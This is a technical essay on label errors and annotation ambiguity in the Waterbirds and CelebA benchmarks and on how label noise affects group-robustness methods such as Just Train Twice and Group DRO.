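To test how wrong labels interact with a spurious cue, Alavi pasted a bird of the other class into some training pictures from the Waterbirds variant with watermarks and kept the old labels. When only the backgrounds were randomized, wrong birds in 5% of the pictures lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When the watermarks were randomized too, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% with wrong birds in 10% of the pictures. Wrong labels make the bird a less reliable guide to the class, so the network relies more on another cue if one is available.

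The effect in ordinary Waterbirds is presumably milder. The three species make up about 1.5% of training pictures, and a network can learn them as exceptions, which it could not do with birds that Alavi swapped at random. Still, some of the reliance on the background could come from the label errors, so the two causes are not entirely separate.

Mislabelled birds may also account for up to a quarter of the apparent errors on waterbirds on land, the worst group. In Alavi's standard training, the network was marked wrong on 25.9% of this group, or about 166 pictures. Up to 43 of these could be meadowlarks, pewees and towhees that it correctly classified as landbirds. Many probably are, because both the land background and the birds' resemblance to other landbirds make that answer more likely.

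The same network must have treated many of these species differently when they appeared over water. Its prediction disagreed with the label on only about 26 of the 642 images labeled as waterbirds on water. If about 43 of those images really show landbirds, the network classified at least 17 of the 43 as waterbirds, either because it had learned the wrong label or because it relied on the water background.

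This limits how much of the gap between the two backgrounds the label errors could create. The gap is 21.8 points (95.9% on water against 74.1% on land). The errors would add most to it if the network called every mislabelled bird "landbird" over land and "waterbird" over water. Without those birds, its accuracy would then be 95.6% on water and 79.4% on land, a gap of 16.2 points, or about three quarters of the original. The other quarter would also involve the background, because in this scenario the network classifies a towhee by its background.

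### Birds in the background, and lakes full of trees

The backgrounds in Waterbirds are photographs from the Places dataset, and some already contain birds. A picture labeled "landbird" may show both a sparrow that Sagawa and colleagues pasted in and a duck that was in the original photograph. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues discovered this problem and removed such pictures by hand.

The label in this example is technically correct because it refers to the pasted bird, but nothing in the picture shows which of the two birds is the labeled one. This problem probably affects landbirds on water most, since ducks and gulls are visible on lakes and oceans more often than birds are in bamboo forests. An extra duck behind a waterbird does not lower accuracy and may even raise it. Background birds could therefore reduce accuracy on landbirds on water, but they are a poor explanation for failures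 on waterbirds among trees.

Birds in the backgrounds also make background swaps slightly harder to interpret. If a swap removes a duck from the background and the prediction changes from "waterbird" to "landbird", the change counts as reliance on the background. That is correct by the causal definition, but the network may have been responding to the duck, which is a real waterbird. Checking the backgrounds for birds before swapping them would remove this doubt.

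A background's label can also fail to match what the image shows. The land or water label comes from the scene's category in Places. A photograph in the category "natural lake" may show mostly trees on the shore, with a strip of water that the pasted bird then covers. The resulting image would look like a forest to a person, but its background label would be water.

Alavi's editing experiments offer an indirect hint that some Waterbirds scenes are ambiguous between land and water. As a control, an image editor redrew part of a background from a description of what was already there. An automatic detector then found that the background had changed between land and water in 6% of the accepted edits in one set and 15% in another. Some of those will be bad edits, but others may be ambiguous scenes.

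Wang and colleagues used a different rule to label the backgrounds of their unaltered CUB photographs. They asked a vision-language model whether any water was visible, including ponds and streams. This rule doesn't rely on a scene category, but it treats a small stream behind a wren the same as an open sea. Neither rule measures how strongly a scene looks like land or water, which is what would matter to a network.

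A wrong background label has a different effect from a wrong bird label. It doesn't turn a correct answer into an error. It puts the picture in the wrong group. Suppose that a share $e$ of the backgrounds with each label actually looks like the other kind, and let $A_w$ and $A_l$ be the accuracy on waterbirds whose backgrounds really look like water and like land. The measured gap between the two groups is

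$$\big[(1-e)A_w + eA_l\big] - \big[(1-e)A_l + eA_w\big] = (1-2e)(A_w - A_l).$$

Wrong background labels make the measured gap smaller than the real one. If one background label in ten were wrong, the 21.8-point gap in Alavi's results would correspond to a real gap of about 27 points. The measured gap would therefore understate the effect of the background, but these errors could not produce a gap if there were none.

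Such errors would matter in training as well. At the same rate of one in ten, about 106 of the 1,057 training pictures of waterbirds on water would look like waterbirds on land. Together with the 50 or so genuine ones, the network would have nearly three times as many examples of the rare combination as the official count of 56. Group DRO, which relies on the group labels, would give extra weight to the official 56 and miss the rest. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, but even a much lower rate would noticeably change the number of useful examples.

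### The corrected dataset and the rise from 60% to 80.8%

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues released a corrected version of Waterbirds that moves the mislabeled landbirds to the right class and removes the pictures with extra birds. They report that the worst-group accuracy of standard training rose from 60% to 80.8% after the correction. If the correction caused this increase, bad data would explain about half of the network's errors on the worst group.

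The comparison does not support that conclusion. The 60% comes from the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, while the 80.8% comes from a new training run by other researchers, who compared methods only on the corrected images. Their comparison therefore has no result for the old images with the new training settings.

New labels on the test images could not have had such a large effect by themselves. A score of 60% means that about 385 of the 642 waterbirds on land counted as correct. In the most favourable case, all 43 mislabelled landbirds were among the errors, and removing them from the group would give

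$$\frac{385}{599} \approx 64.3\%.$$

If the network had instead called all 43 "waterbird", its score would have fallen to 342 out of 599, or 57.1%. At least 16 of the 21 points must therefore come from something else. Cleaner training labels, the removal of pictures with extra birds, or a different training run could each account for some of them.

Other results for standard training on the original data suggest that the training run was a large part of it:

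| Source | Waterbirds version | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, first experiments | Original | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, best settings | Original | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Original | 72.6% | |
| Luo and colleagues | Original | 73.2% | |
| Alavi | Original | 74.1% | 86.3% |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Corrected | 80.8% | 89.3% |

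Three later papers report between 72.6% and 74.1% without any correction. Against these baselines, the gain from the corrected data is seven or eight points instead of twenty-one. Relabelling the test images could account for much of that gain. In the most favourable case, it would raise Alavi's 74.1% to 79.4%, about one and a half points below the corrected score.

Average accuracy gives another reason to doubt the comparison with 2019. It was 97.3% in the first experiments of Sagawa and colleagues but is 94.0% on the corrected data, and fixing labels should not lower it. Either the training differed in some important way, or the two papers computed the average differently. The average would be lower without the weights that Sagawa and colleagues use.

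The Group DRO scores allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because two of the papers include their own runs of both Group DRO and standard training. Training differences that affect both methods equally cancel out. On the original data, Alavi found Group DRO 12.2 points ahead of standard training. On the corrected data, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found it 8.5 points ahead. About two thirds of the lead remains, whereas most of it should have disappeared if label errors were the main reason standard training does badly. The 3.7-point change could easily be noise, since the Group DRO score on the corrected data has a reported spread of 3.1 points.

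Group DRO does not clearly improve with the correction. It scores 89.3%, between Alavi's 86.3% and the 91.4% reported in 2019, even though the correction removes the ceiling of about 93%. If clean labels could still help it much, it should have scored higher.

So correcting the labels probably raises worst-group accuracy by a few points, perhaps by as many as seven or eight. A matched experiment would take little compute and would replace these estimates with measurements. One would train the same network with the same settings and random seeds, once on the original training labels and once on the corrected ones, and score both networks under both versions of the test labels. Rescoring the network trained on the original labels would show how many of its apparent errors were correct answers. Comparing the two networks under the corrected test labels would show how much the wrong labels had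 harmed training. The pictures with extra birds should stay in both datasets at first, because removing them at the same time would change how hard the images are as well as how they are labeled.

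## Annotation ambiguity in CelebA and at the edge of the bird classes

Anyone can correct the label of a Western Meadowlark by checking it against the published list of waterbirds, but there is no such list for blond hair. CelebA's creators wrote only that "a professional labeling company" annotated the images. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that CelebA's creators did not describe how the company chose the values.

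Without a definition of blond hair, many disagreements about the label are cases of annotation ambiguity, not label error. Looking at the image again settles an error, but an ambiguous case stays unresolved until someone chooses an answer, and a different choice would often be just as defensible.

Dark blond hair is the clearest example of this ambiguity. Hair colour varies continuously from blond to brown, so any line between them is a matter of convention. Grey hair is also ambiguous. CelebA has a separate "Gray_Hair" attribute, but nobody has specified whether silver hair on a formerly blond man can also count as blond.

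Dyed hair stops being ambiguous once someone decides whether the label describes the colour in the picture or the person's natural colour. A naturally dark-haired man with bleached hair is then easy to label, and a label that breaks the rule is an error. Bad lighting, by contrast, hides the hair's colour. A second photograph taken in daylight would show it, but the classifier has only the first.

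Even simple attributes have cases that the definition doesn't settle. Wu and colleagues had two people label 1,000 faces, and the two disagreed about eyeglasses on only three. All three showed glasses pushed up onto the head, a case that one more sentence of instructions would have settled.

### Two annotators and 5,068 duplicate faces

Two annotators independently labelled all 40 attributes on 1,000 cropped faces drawn at random from CelebA. They disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about sex on 23.

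The annotators agreed on 90% of images partly because most people are not blond and it is easy to agree about black hair. Wu and colleagues don't report how many faces each annotator called blond. If each chose about 16%, the share of "blond" labels in their second experiment, they would have agreed on about 108 blond faces, and each would have chosen about 50 more that the other rejected. When one of them said "blond", the other would have agreed only about two thirds of the time.

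The second experiment tested CelebA's labels. The dataset's images come from the web, and the same photograph sometimes appears twice with different editing or brightness. Wu and colleagues used a face-recognition network to find very similar images of the same person, and then removed by hand the pairs that were only near-duplicates. Of the 5,068 remaining pairs, 112 had contradictory labels for blond hair and 12 for sex.

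These counts depend on how common an attribute is, so the researchers also calculated an inconsistency score:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{N_{\text{differ}}}{2p(1-p)\,N_{\text{pairs}}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{differ}}$ is the number of contradictory pairs, $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the total number of pairs, and $p$ is the share of images labelled "yes". The denominator is the number of pairs expected to differ if the same share of "yes" labels were assigned at random. (The paper's text calls it the number expected to agree, but its scores fit only the number expected to differ.) A score of 0 means the labels are perfectly consistent, and 1 means they are no more consistent than random ones. For blond hair, $p$ is 15.8% and random labels would produce about 1,352 contradictory pairs, so the score is 112 divided by 1,352, or 0.083.

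| Attribute | Annotators disagree (of 1,000 images) | Duplicates disagree (of 5,068 pairs) | Inconsistency score | "Yes" labels that are wrong | "No" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown hair | 284 | 376 | 0.226 | Not audited | Not audited |
| Black hair | 232 | 270 | 0.144 | Not audited | Not audited |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 | Not audited | Not audited |
| Gray hair | 37 | 49 | 0.096 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
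| Bald | 18 | 25 | 0.084 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The same correction for chance gives the two annotators a score of 0.38, because random labels at a rate of 15.8% would have made them disagree on about 267 images and they disagreed on 101. CelebA's labels for blond hair are therefore much more consistent with each other than the two annotators were. Perhaps the same person labelled both copies of many photographs, or the company had its own rule. In either case, a network could learn the company's cutoff for blond hair, even though it is arbitrary. That would explain how a network with standard training can match the label on 85% to 89% of blond women when a second human matches the first only about two thirds of the time.

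Of the 1,606 images labelled "blond" in the duplicate pairs, 7% have a copy labelled "not blond". Some of these contradictions may come from differences in brightness, since hair looks browner in a darker copy. Models trained with the standard method misclassify more than half of blond men, so if the rate of contradictory labels is similar for this group, inconsistent labels explain only a small part of its low score.

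But these figures don't show whether the rate is similar, because Wu and colleagues did not split any of them by sex. Splitting the first experiment would not have helped much, because blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA and 1,000 random images should contain about nine of them.

### The error rate that nobody measured

Wu and colleagues audited only the attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, which excluded blond hair, at 89.9%. For each of the 12 attributes that qualified, two people labelled at least 500 images for each original CelebA value, and reconsidered the ones they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The last two columns of the table compare CelebA's labels with that consensus.

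The result for baldness shows that consistent labels can still be wrong. Its inconsistency score is almost the same as that for blond hair, yet the auditors judged that 43% of the people labelled "bald" were not bald. Wu and colleagues suspect that ambiguous definitions caused many of the errors for bald and gray hair. If so, some of the errors the audit counted may reflect a difference between the company's standard and the auditors'.

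The 95% cut-off also favoured rare attributes. Only about 5% of the faces have gray hair, so random labels would have produced about 101 disagreements. The 37 actual disagreements correspond to a chance-corrected score of 0.37, close to the 0.38 for blond hair. Gray hair passed and blond hair failed mainly because gray hair is rarer. The 17% error rate for "gray" is therefore the most natural comparison for "blond", although the true figure could be much higher or lower.

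Other audits of CelebA do not fill this gap. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (Thyagarajan et al., 2023) uses an automated method and estimates that over 30,000 images, about 15%, are incorrectly tagged. But each image has 40 labels. If errors were independent, an average error rate of 1% per label would give a third of the images at least one wrong label, so the overall figures are little help in estimating how often the blond hair label is wrong.

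For *MAAD-Face* (2020), three people checked CelebA's labels one attribute at a time. Wu and colleagues report that these checkers looked at 50 "yes" and 50 "no" images for each attribute. Fifty random images labelled "blond" would include about three men.

### Are the labels of blond men unusual?

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, come closest to directly answering whether annotators applied the label "blond" differently to men and women. They looked through examples of CelebA's attributes and sorted the attributes into three categories. They considered straight hair and big lips inconsistently labelled. "Young" and "Attractive" seemed to depend on the person's sex, and men labelled "young" looked much older than women with the same label. They judged blond hair to be labelled reasonably consistently and independently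 of sex. This is some evidence that annotators used the same standard for both sexes, but the paper gives no counts, and a visual check could easily miss a small difference.

*SpurLens* (2025) provides a rough automated check of the labels on blond men. It reports results from prompting Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, to say whether the person in each CelebA image had blond hair. Without any training on the task, the model gave answers that matched the labels for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, but only 81.7% of non-blond men and 74.8% of non-blond women.

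Qwen2-VL seems to apply a much looser standard for "blond" than CelebA does. With the group sizes of the official test set, it would classify about 1,550 men as blond, of whom only about 174 would have that label in CelebA. Its high accuracy on blond men is therefore less impressive than it looks. Assuming the model did not learn CelebA's labels from its training data, that accuracy still suggests that few of the men labelled "blond" have plainly dark hair, because even a loose standard would exclude them. But it cannot show how many have light brown hair if the model classifies light brown as blond.

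The paper notes that when the model and the label differ, hair colour is often ambiguous even to humans, and it shows some examples. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) also shows celebrities with debatable hair colour. In that study, the output of another vision-language model, BLIP, differed from the label for 1,679 of 3,839 selected CelebA images (44%). The selection contained many ambiguous or possibly mislabelled images, so this rate is weak evidence about CelebA as a whole. Neither result is a substitute for having people relabel the images of blond men.

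The evidence of double standards is better for other CelebA attributes. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found that women get the label "Attractive" more often than men overall, but that a group of traits including ageing and facial hair lowers the odds of that label much more for women. Attractiveness is more a matter of taste than hair colour is, so this shows only that the annotators sometimes judged the sexes differently.

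*Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) examines whether annotators give men and women the same label when they have the same expression. The same question could be asked about hair colour, which should be easier to match between men and women than expression. CelebAMask-HQ provides outlines of the hair in 30,000 CelebA images. A researcher could use them to cut out small patches of hair, hide the faces, and ask new annotators which patches are blond. If they rejected a much larger share of the patches from blond-labelled men than from blond-labelled women, the original annotators probably used a looser standard for men.

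### How a double standard lowers accuracy on blond men

Suppose annotators call a woman blond when her hair's lightness $h$ is above $t_w$, and a man blond when his is above $t_m$. A model that measures lightness perfectly and ignores sex has to use a single threshold for both. Since 94% of the blond faces in training are women, that threshold will be close to $t_w$.

If annotators are more lenient with men, so that $t_m < t_w$, the model misses every man whose hair is between the two thresholds. Its accuracy on blond men is then

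$$P(h > t_w \mid h > t_m,\ \text{man}).$$

The difference between the thresholds can be small. Of the 7,715 men in the test set, 180 are labeled "blond". If 90 of those 180 fall between the thresholds, the model scores 50% on blond men, close to what standard training gets. Yet the double standard changes the label of only about one man in 86.

If hair lightness among men is normally distributed, a gap of 0.28 standard deviations between the thresholds would be enough. Blond men are in the tail of the distribution, so many of them are only just above the threshold. The same gap would exclude about a third of blond women, because blond hair is more common among women and a larger share of them are well above the threshold.

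For the same reason, ambiguity can hurt blond men more even if annotators treat both sexes alike. On these assumptions, a model whose threshold for "blond" is slightly too high for everyone misses half of the blond men and a third of the blond women, even if it uses no information about sex. This explanation also fits the results of rebalancing the last layer, which sharply raised accuracy on blond men but made the model label many more people blond in every group.

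If annotators instead held men to a stricter standard, with $t_m > t_w$, the model would still recognise all the blond men but would wrongly call some non-blond men blond. In Alavi's runs, standard training got 99.4% of non-blond men right, so it made at most about 45 such mistakes in the test set. A double standard can therefore explain the low score on blond men only if annotators were more lenient with men. They may have been, since fair hair stands out more on a man when few other men have it, but none of the audits measured this.

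If annotators labeled men as blond more leniently than women, a network that used sex to lower its threshold for men would match the labels better and score higher on blond men. A low score on blond men would then come from ignoring sex, not from relying on it as is usually assumed.

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, found reason to suspect that something other than the number of images in each group links blond hair to sex. They used attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, and measured how much the maps for blond hair and wavy hair each overlapped with the map for "Male". When they varied the correlation between each hair label and "Male" in the training data, the overlap changed strongly for wavy hair but not for blond hair. They conclude that blond hair and sex may share a hidden confounder, a third factor that affects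 both.

A double standard could be that factor, because the label would depend partly on the face even in a balanced dataset. But a network that had learned the double standard should do well on blond men, and these networks usually don't. Hair length and the visible area of hair seem at least as likely, and earlier studies had identified both as unlabelled biases in CelebA. Attention maps cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they show only where a network finds its information.

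### Scoring the disputed pictures

When careful people disagree about a picture, the simplest way for a benchmark to label it is by majority vote. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, found that CelebA's labels were inconsistent across images of the same person. When they labelled two other datasets, they had three volunteers vote on each attribute.

Majority voting works well against errors. If each of three annotators independently errs 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if each annotator is equally likely to call someone's hair blond or brown, the majority label is also equally likely to be either. Voting also preserves any standard that the annotators share, so three people who are all lenient with men would produce the same skewed labels as one.

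Soft labels keep the disagreement. If two out of three annotators say "blond", the label is $q = 2/3$, and training minimises

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the model's predicted probability of "blond". The loss is lowest when $p = q$, so the model learns to be unsure where people are. In testing, the answer "blond" would earn two thirds of a point. Even a perfect model then scores below 100% on a group with many disputed pictures, and the shortfall measures how ambiguous the group is. The cost is that several people have to label every image.

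A "cannot tell" value suits images in which the evidence is missing, such as hair under a hat or in deep shadow, but not dark blond hair, which may be visible. Wu and colleagues introduced such a value, "information not visible", when they corrected CelebA's labels for slightly open mouths. They gave it to 797 images and dropped another 166 as unusable. They did not check every image by hand, so there may be more such images.

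The option not to choose a label can matter a great deal. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) compares new human labels for a person's gender with labels that earlier researchers had derived from captions. The two sets agreed on 66.3% of 5,413 images and contradicted each other on 1.4%. Because annotators were not forced to choose, the new annotations also showed that the other 32.3% could not be reliably labelled with one gender, for instance when the person was too small.

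Researchers can also drop the disputed pictures, which is easy but changes what the benchmark measures. The remaining blond men would be the obviously blond ones, so any model's accuracy on them would probably rise. If many blond men have borderline hair, dropping them would also shrink a group that has only 180 test images. Using another model to choose which pictures to drop, as in the BLIP experiment, is worse because the benchmark then depends on that model's standard. It would be fairer to score the agreed and disputed pictures separately and state how many disputed ones each group contains.

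Any labelling rule should apply to both the training and the test labels. Wu and colleagues trained four networks to detect open mouths. The networks scored about 94% when trained and tested on the original labels and about 95% when trained and tested on corrected labels, but only 85% to 86% when trained on the original labels and tested on corrected ones. Relabelling only the blond men in CelebA's test set could cause a similar drop, part of which would occur because the networks had learned a different standard for blond hair.

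### Kingfishers and waterthrushes

The bird classes have disputed members too. Kingfishers hunt over water and waterthrushes feed along streams, but Waterbirds labels both as landbirds because neither is on the list of seabirds and waterfowl. These labels follow the published definition, unlike the meadowlark's, so the dispute is about whether that definition matches what people mean by "waterbird".

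CUB has five species of kingfisher and two of waterthrush, with about 59 pictures of each species, which together make up roughly 4.5% of the landbird images. As with the mislabelled species, a network trained on Waterbirds can learn these labels, while CLIP may well classify a kingfisher as a waterbird and be scored as wrong. But the choice of background did not depend on species, so these birds cannot by themselves explain why landbirds do worse on water.

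## How label noise concentrates in small groups

Even when a dataset has a low overall error rate, a large share of the labels in a small group can be wrong, because mislabeled examples from a large group can end up in it. Suppose CelebA's annotators wrongly marked 0.5% of the non-blond men as blond. The training set has 66,874 non-blond men, so about 334 would be mislabeled. Only 1,387 men in the set are labeled blond, so about a quarter of them would not be blond. The same error rate in the other direction would have little effect, because it would add only about seven blond men to a group of nearly 67,000.

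In general, let $N_s$ and $N_l$ be the true sizes of a small group and of the large group that annotators confuse it with, such as blond and non-blond men. Let $e$ be the share of the large group that gets the small group's label, and $d$ the share of the small group that gets the large group's label. Among the images labelled as the small group, the wrong share is

$$w = \frac{e N_l}{e N_l + (1-d) N_s}.$$

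The result depends mostly on the ratio of the two sizes. The table shows the formula's results for random flips, where $e = d$, with the official training counts used as the true counts.

| Small group | Large group it gets errors from | Size ratio | Wrong share at 1% flips | At 10% flips | At 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | 62 | 39% | 87% | 96% |
| Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | 5.7 | 5% | 39% | 71% |
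| Blond man | Non-blond man | 48 | 33% | 84% | 95% |
| Blond woman | Non-blond woman | 3.1 | 3% | 26% | 57% |

The formula assumes that a wrong class label does not affect the second attribute. This holds in CelebA, where a photograph of a man still shows a man if his hair colour is mislabelled, but not for the real errors in Waterbirds. Three species there were mislabelled as waterbirds and given backgrounds based on that label, so they were not concentrated on land backgrounds.

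### Uniform, class-dependent and group-dependent noise

How far noise concentrates also depends on which images annotators get wrong. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* gives each group $g$ its own noise rate $\eta_g$. With two classes, a true label $y$ and a recorded label $\tilde{y}$, this is

$$P(\tilde{y} \neq y \mid y, g) = \eta_g.$$

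Label noise is uniform if every group has the same rate of wrong labels, as when annotators press the wrong key at random. It is class-dependent if the rate depends only on the true class. The text search that probably mislabeled three landbird species as waterbirds made errors of this kind, since it mislabeled no waterbirds as landbirds. Noise is group-dependent if the rate differs between groups of the same class. For instance, annotators who were readier to call men blond than women would mislabel a larger share of non-blond men than of non-blond women.

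An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to label quality in a small group. The 334 errors in the hypothetical example are 0.2% of CelebA's training images. If the same number of blond women had been mislabeled "non-blond" instead, no group would have noticeably worse labels.

### Wrong class labels and wrong group labels

Wrong class labels in the test set distort the score on any group as the mislabelled species do in Waterbirds. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the genuine members of a group, and $b$ its accuracy on the misplaced images when judged by their true class. Its score on the group is then

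$$s = (1-w)\,a + w\,(1-b).$$

If a fraction $w$ of a group's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores $1-w$ on that group. CelebA's test set has 7,535 images labelled as non-blond men and 180 labelled as blond men. If 0.5% of non-blond men were mislabelled as blond, about 38 of the 180 labels would be wrong, and a perfect classifier would score 79% on that group. The standard model of Liu and colleagues scored 47.2% on blond men and 99.3% on non-blond men. With this much label noise, it would be recognising about 60% of the men who are actually blond.

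Scores on CelebA suggest that random errors are rarer than this. Alavi's network, with its last layer refitted on balanced groups, matched the label on 91.7% of blond men but classified only 8.7% of non-blond men as blond. If the men mislabeled as blond looked like other non-blond men, the network would have classified few of them as blond, and it could reach 91.7% only if $w$ were at most about 9%. At that limit, roughly 0.2% of non-blond men would be mislabeled. The bound is rough because there are only 180 test images of blond men. It also doesn't cover borderline cases, such as men with light brown hair, whom a network may well classify as blond just as the annotator did.

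Wrong group labels, like the doubtful backgrounds in Waterbirds, cause a classifier's answers to be counted in the wrong group. If CelebA labels a blond woman as male, a correct answer of "blond" counts towards the accuracy on blond men. Since standard training does better on blond women than on blond men, such errors would inflate that accuracy. They may be common. Wu and colleagues judged 4.2% of "male" labels wrong, which would mean about 2,900 women among the faces labelled male in the training set. If those women were blond as often as the women labelled female, nearly 700 of them would be in the group of 1,387 "blond men". The real number may be far smaller, because women whom annotators mistook for men are probably not typical. Someone could check by looking through the 1,387 photographs.

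Errors in group labels don't affect standard training, which doesn't use them, but they do affect methods that balance groups. If 5% of the background labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 53 waterbirds on water would be mislabeled as being on land, and only 53 waterbirds on land would be labeled correctly. Half of the images in that labeled minority group would then show water. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied methods that retrain the last layer after discarding or reweighting images to balance the groups. On several datasets, with 5% noise in the group labels, their own method, which doesn't use those labels, overtook the best methods that do.

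### Flipping labels on purpose

The direct way to measure the effect of wrong class labels is to add more of them. *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and trained a ResNet-50 with several methods. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* (2026) repeated the design with other methods, flipping only training labels and averaging over three runs. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with the first three rows from the 2022 paper and the last three from the 2026 paper.

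| Method | Waterbirds at 0 / 10 / 20 / 30% flips | CelebA at 0 / 10 / 20 / 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.7 / 64.8 / 64.9 / 62.9 | 48.7 / 47.7 / 48.0 / 48.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 / 56.5 / 6.0 / 2.7 | 82.2 / 74.8 / 24.5 / 15.1 |
| END | 82.8 / 84.2 / 83.2 / 81.8 | 82.6 / 79.7 / 81.1 / 77.8 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 / 72.9 / 54.3 / 52.2 | 89.3 / 66.9 / 59.5 / 54.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 / 82.4 / 74.7 / 68.9 | 83.9 / 80.0 / 78.1 / 70.2 |
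| POTER | 90.9 / 89.4 / 87.9 / 85.3 | 90.4 / 87.6 / 82.8 / 78.2 |

With standard training, label noise hardly changes accuracy on the worst group, even though average accuracy falls from 96.9% to 89.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.2% to 85.8% on CelebA. At 10% noise, almost nine in ten Waterbirds training images labelled as waterbirds on land show landbirds. But standard training gives that group very little weight, and the model probably learns to recognize waterbirds mostly from the thousand or so pictured on water, so the wrong labels do little harm.

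Label noise most harms methods designed to help small groups, such as Just Train Twice and Group DRO. Both give more weight to images or groups with a high loss, and a mislabelled image usually has a high loss.

### Why Just Train Twice selects mislabelled images

Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training. It works in two stages:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early. Collect the training images it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
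2. Train a new model on all the images, counting each one in $E$ as if it appeared $\lambda$ times.

With $\ell_i$ for the loss on image $i$, the second stage minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i + (\lambda - 1)\sum_{i \in E} \ell_i.$$

Training has to stop early because a network that trains long enough fits every image, which leaves $E$ empty. On Waterbirds, the error set of Liu and colleagues contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. On CelebA, it contained 94.7% of the blond men, who made up 9.4% of it. Swapping each image in the set for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only 0.7 points, so the method seems to work by changing how much weight each group gets.

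Random label flips change that balance. The percentages imply an error set of roughly 260 images on Waterbirds. Flipping 10% of the 4,795 training labels would mislabel about 480 images. If the first model predicted the true class of those images, its predictions would not match their labels, and nearly all of them would enter the error set. About two thirds of the set would then be mislabelled, and the share of genuine waterbirds on land in it would fall from 19% to about 6%.

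With a large enough $\lambda$, the second model learns the labels backwards. Among similar images, a share $\eta$ has the wrong label and counts $\lambda$ times, while the rest count once. The wrong labels outweigh the right ones when

$$\lambda > \frac{1-\eta}{\eta},$$

which is 9 at 10% noise and only 2.3 at 30%. This is probably what happened to Oh and colleagues. At 30% noise, the average accuracy of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds was 10.7%, far below the 50% that coin flips would give.

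The collapse is weaker evidence about how the method performs when properly tuned. With $\lambda = 1$ the method is the same as standard training, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, it should do at least as well if the validation set is large enough. A score of 2.7%, against 62.9% for standard training, suggests that $\lambda$ stayed at a value suited to clean labels. The 2026 paper reprints these results instead of rerunning the method, so it does not independently check them.

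*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains that a loss that tolerates label noise cannot make these two-stage methods robust, because the wrong labels have already got into the error set. Methods for learning from noisy data often assume that images with a low loss have correct labels, which is the opposite of the premise behind Just Train Twice. Applied to Waterbirds, they could easily throw out correctly labelled waterbirds on land.

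Oh and colleagues' own method, END, selects images on which the first model is uncertain, rather than images it gets wrong. They prove for a simplified linear model that high-loss images are more likely than average to have a wrong label, but uncertain images are not. To keep the first model from memorising wrong labels, they train it with a noise-tolerant loss and penalise overconfidence. END does slightly worse than Just Train Twice on the original Waterbirds labels but loses only one point at 30% label noise.

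### What noise does to Group DRO

Group DRO has a problem even without an error set, because flipping an image's class label normally moves it into another group. At 10% noise, 87% of the images labeled as waterbirds on land actually show landbirds. If the method gives the two land groups equal weight, landbirds on land have a total weight of almost 1 with the label "landbird" and 0.87 with the label "waterbird", so the two nearly cancel. At 30% noise, the weights are 0.99 and 0.96. The correct label still has more weight, but the difference is so small that a network trained on a few thousand images could easily end up guessing. Group DRO scored 52.2%, about what guessing would give.

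If this explanation is right, noise should also damage the large groups. Oh and colleagues' runs of SSA, a method that estimates the group labels and then applies Group DRO, provide some evidence for that. At 30% noise, its average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.8% to 77.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was not much lower, at 74.7%.

Balancing the groups seems to be enough to cause the drop. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) gave every method the group labels, so even their version of standard training weighted the four groups equally. At 10% noise, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. Group DRO fell almost as far, from 84.9% to 61.9% on Waterbirds and from 87.6% to 63.0% on CelebA. Qiao and Low warn that their Group DRO scores on clean labels are well below published ones,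 so the ranking of the two methods means little. But both methods lost most or all of the advantage that balancing groups usually gives.

The 2026 paper also tests noise confined to the minority groups, by flipping 10% to 60% of the labels of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, or of blond men. On Waterbirds, even 60% is only 144 images, or 3% of the training set. KNN-RAD, which corrects each label from the labels of similar images before retraining the last layer, fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds. It lost 35 points between 40% and 50% noise, perhaps because wrong labels then become the majority among similar images and the correction spreads them. The paper's own method, POTER, gives more weight to training images that resemble a small set of validation images with trusted labels. It fell only from 90.0% to 78.3%.

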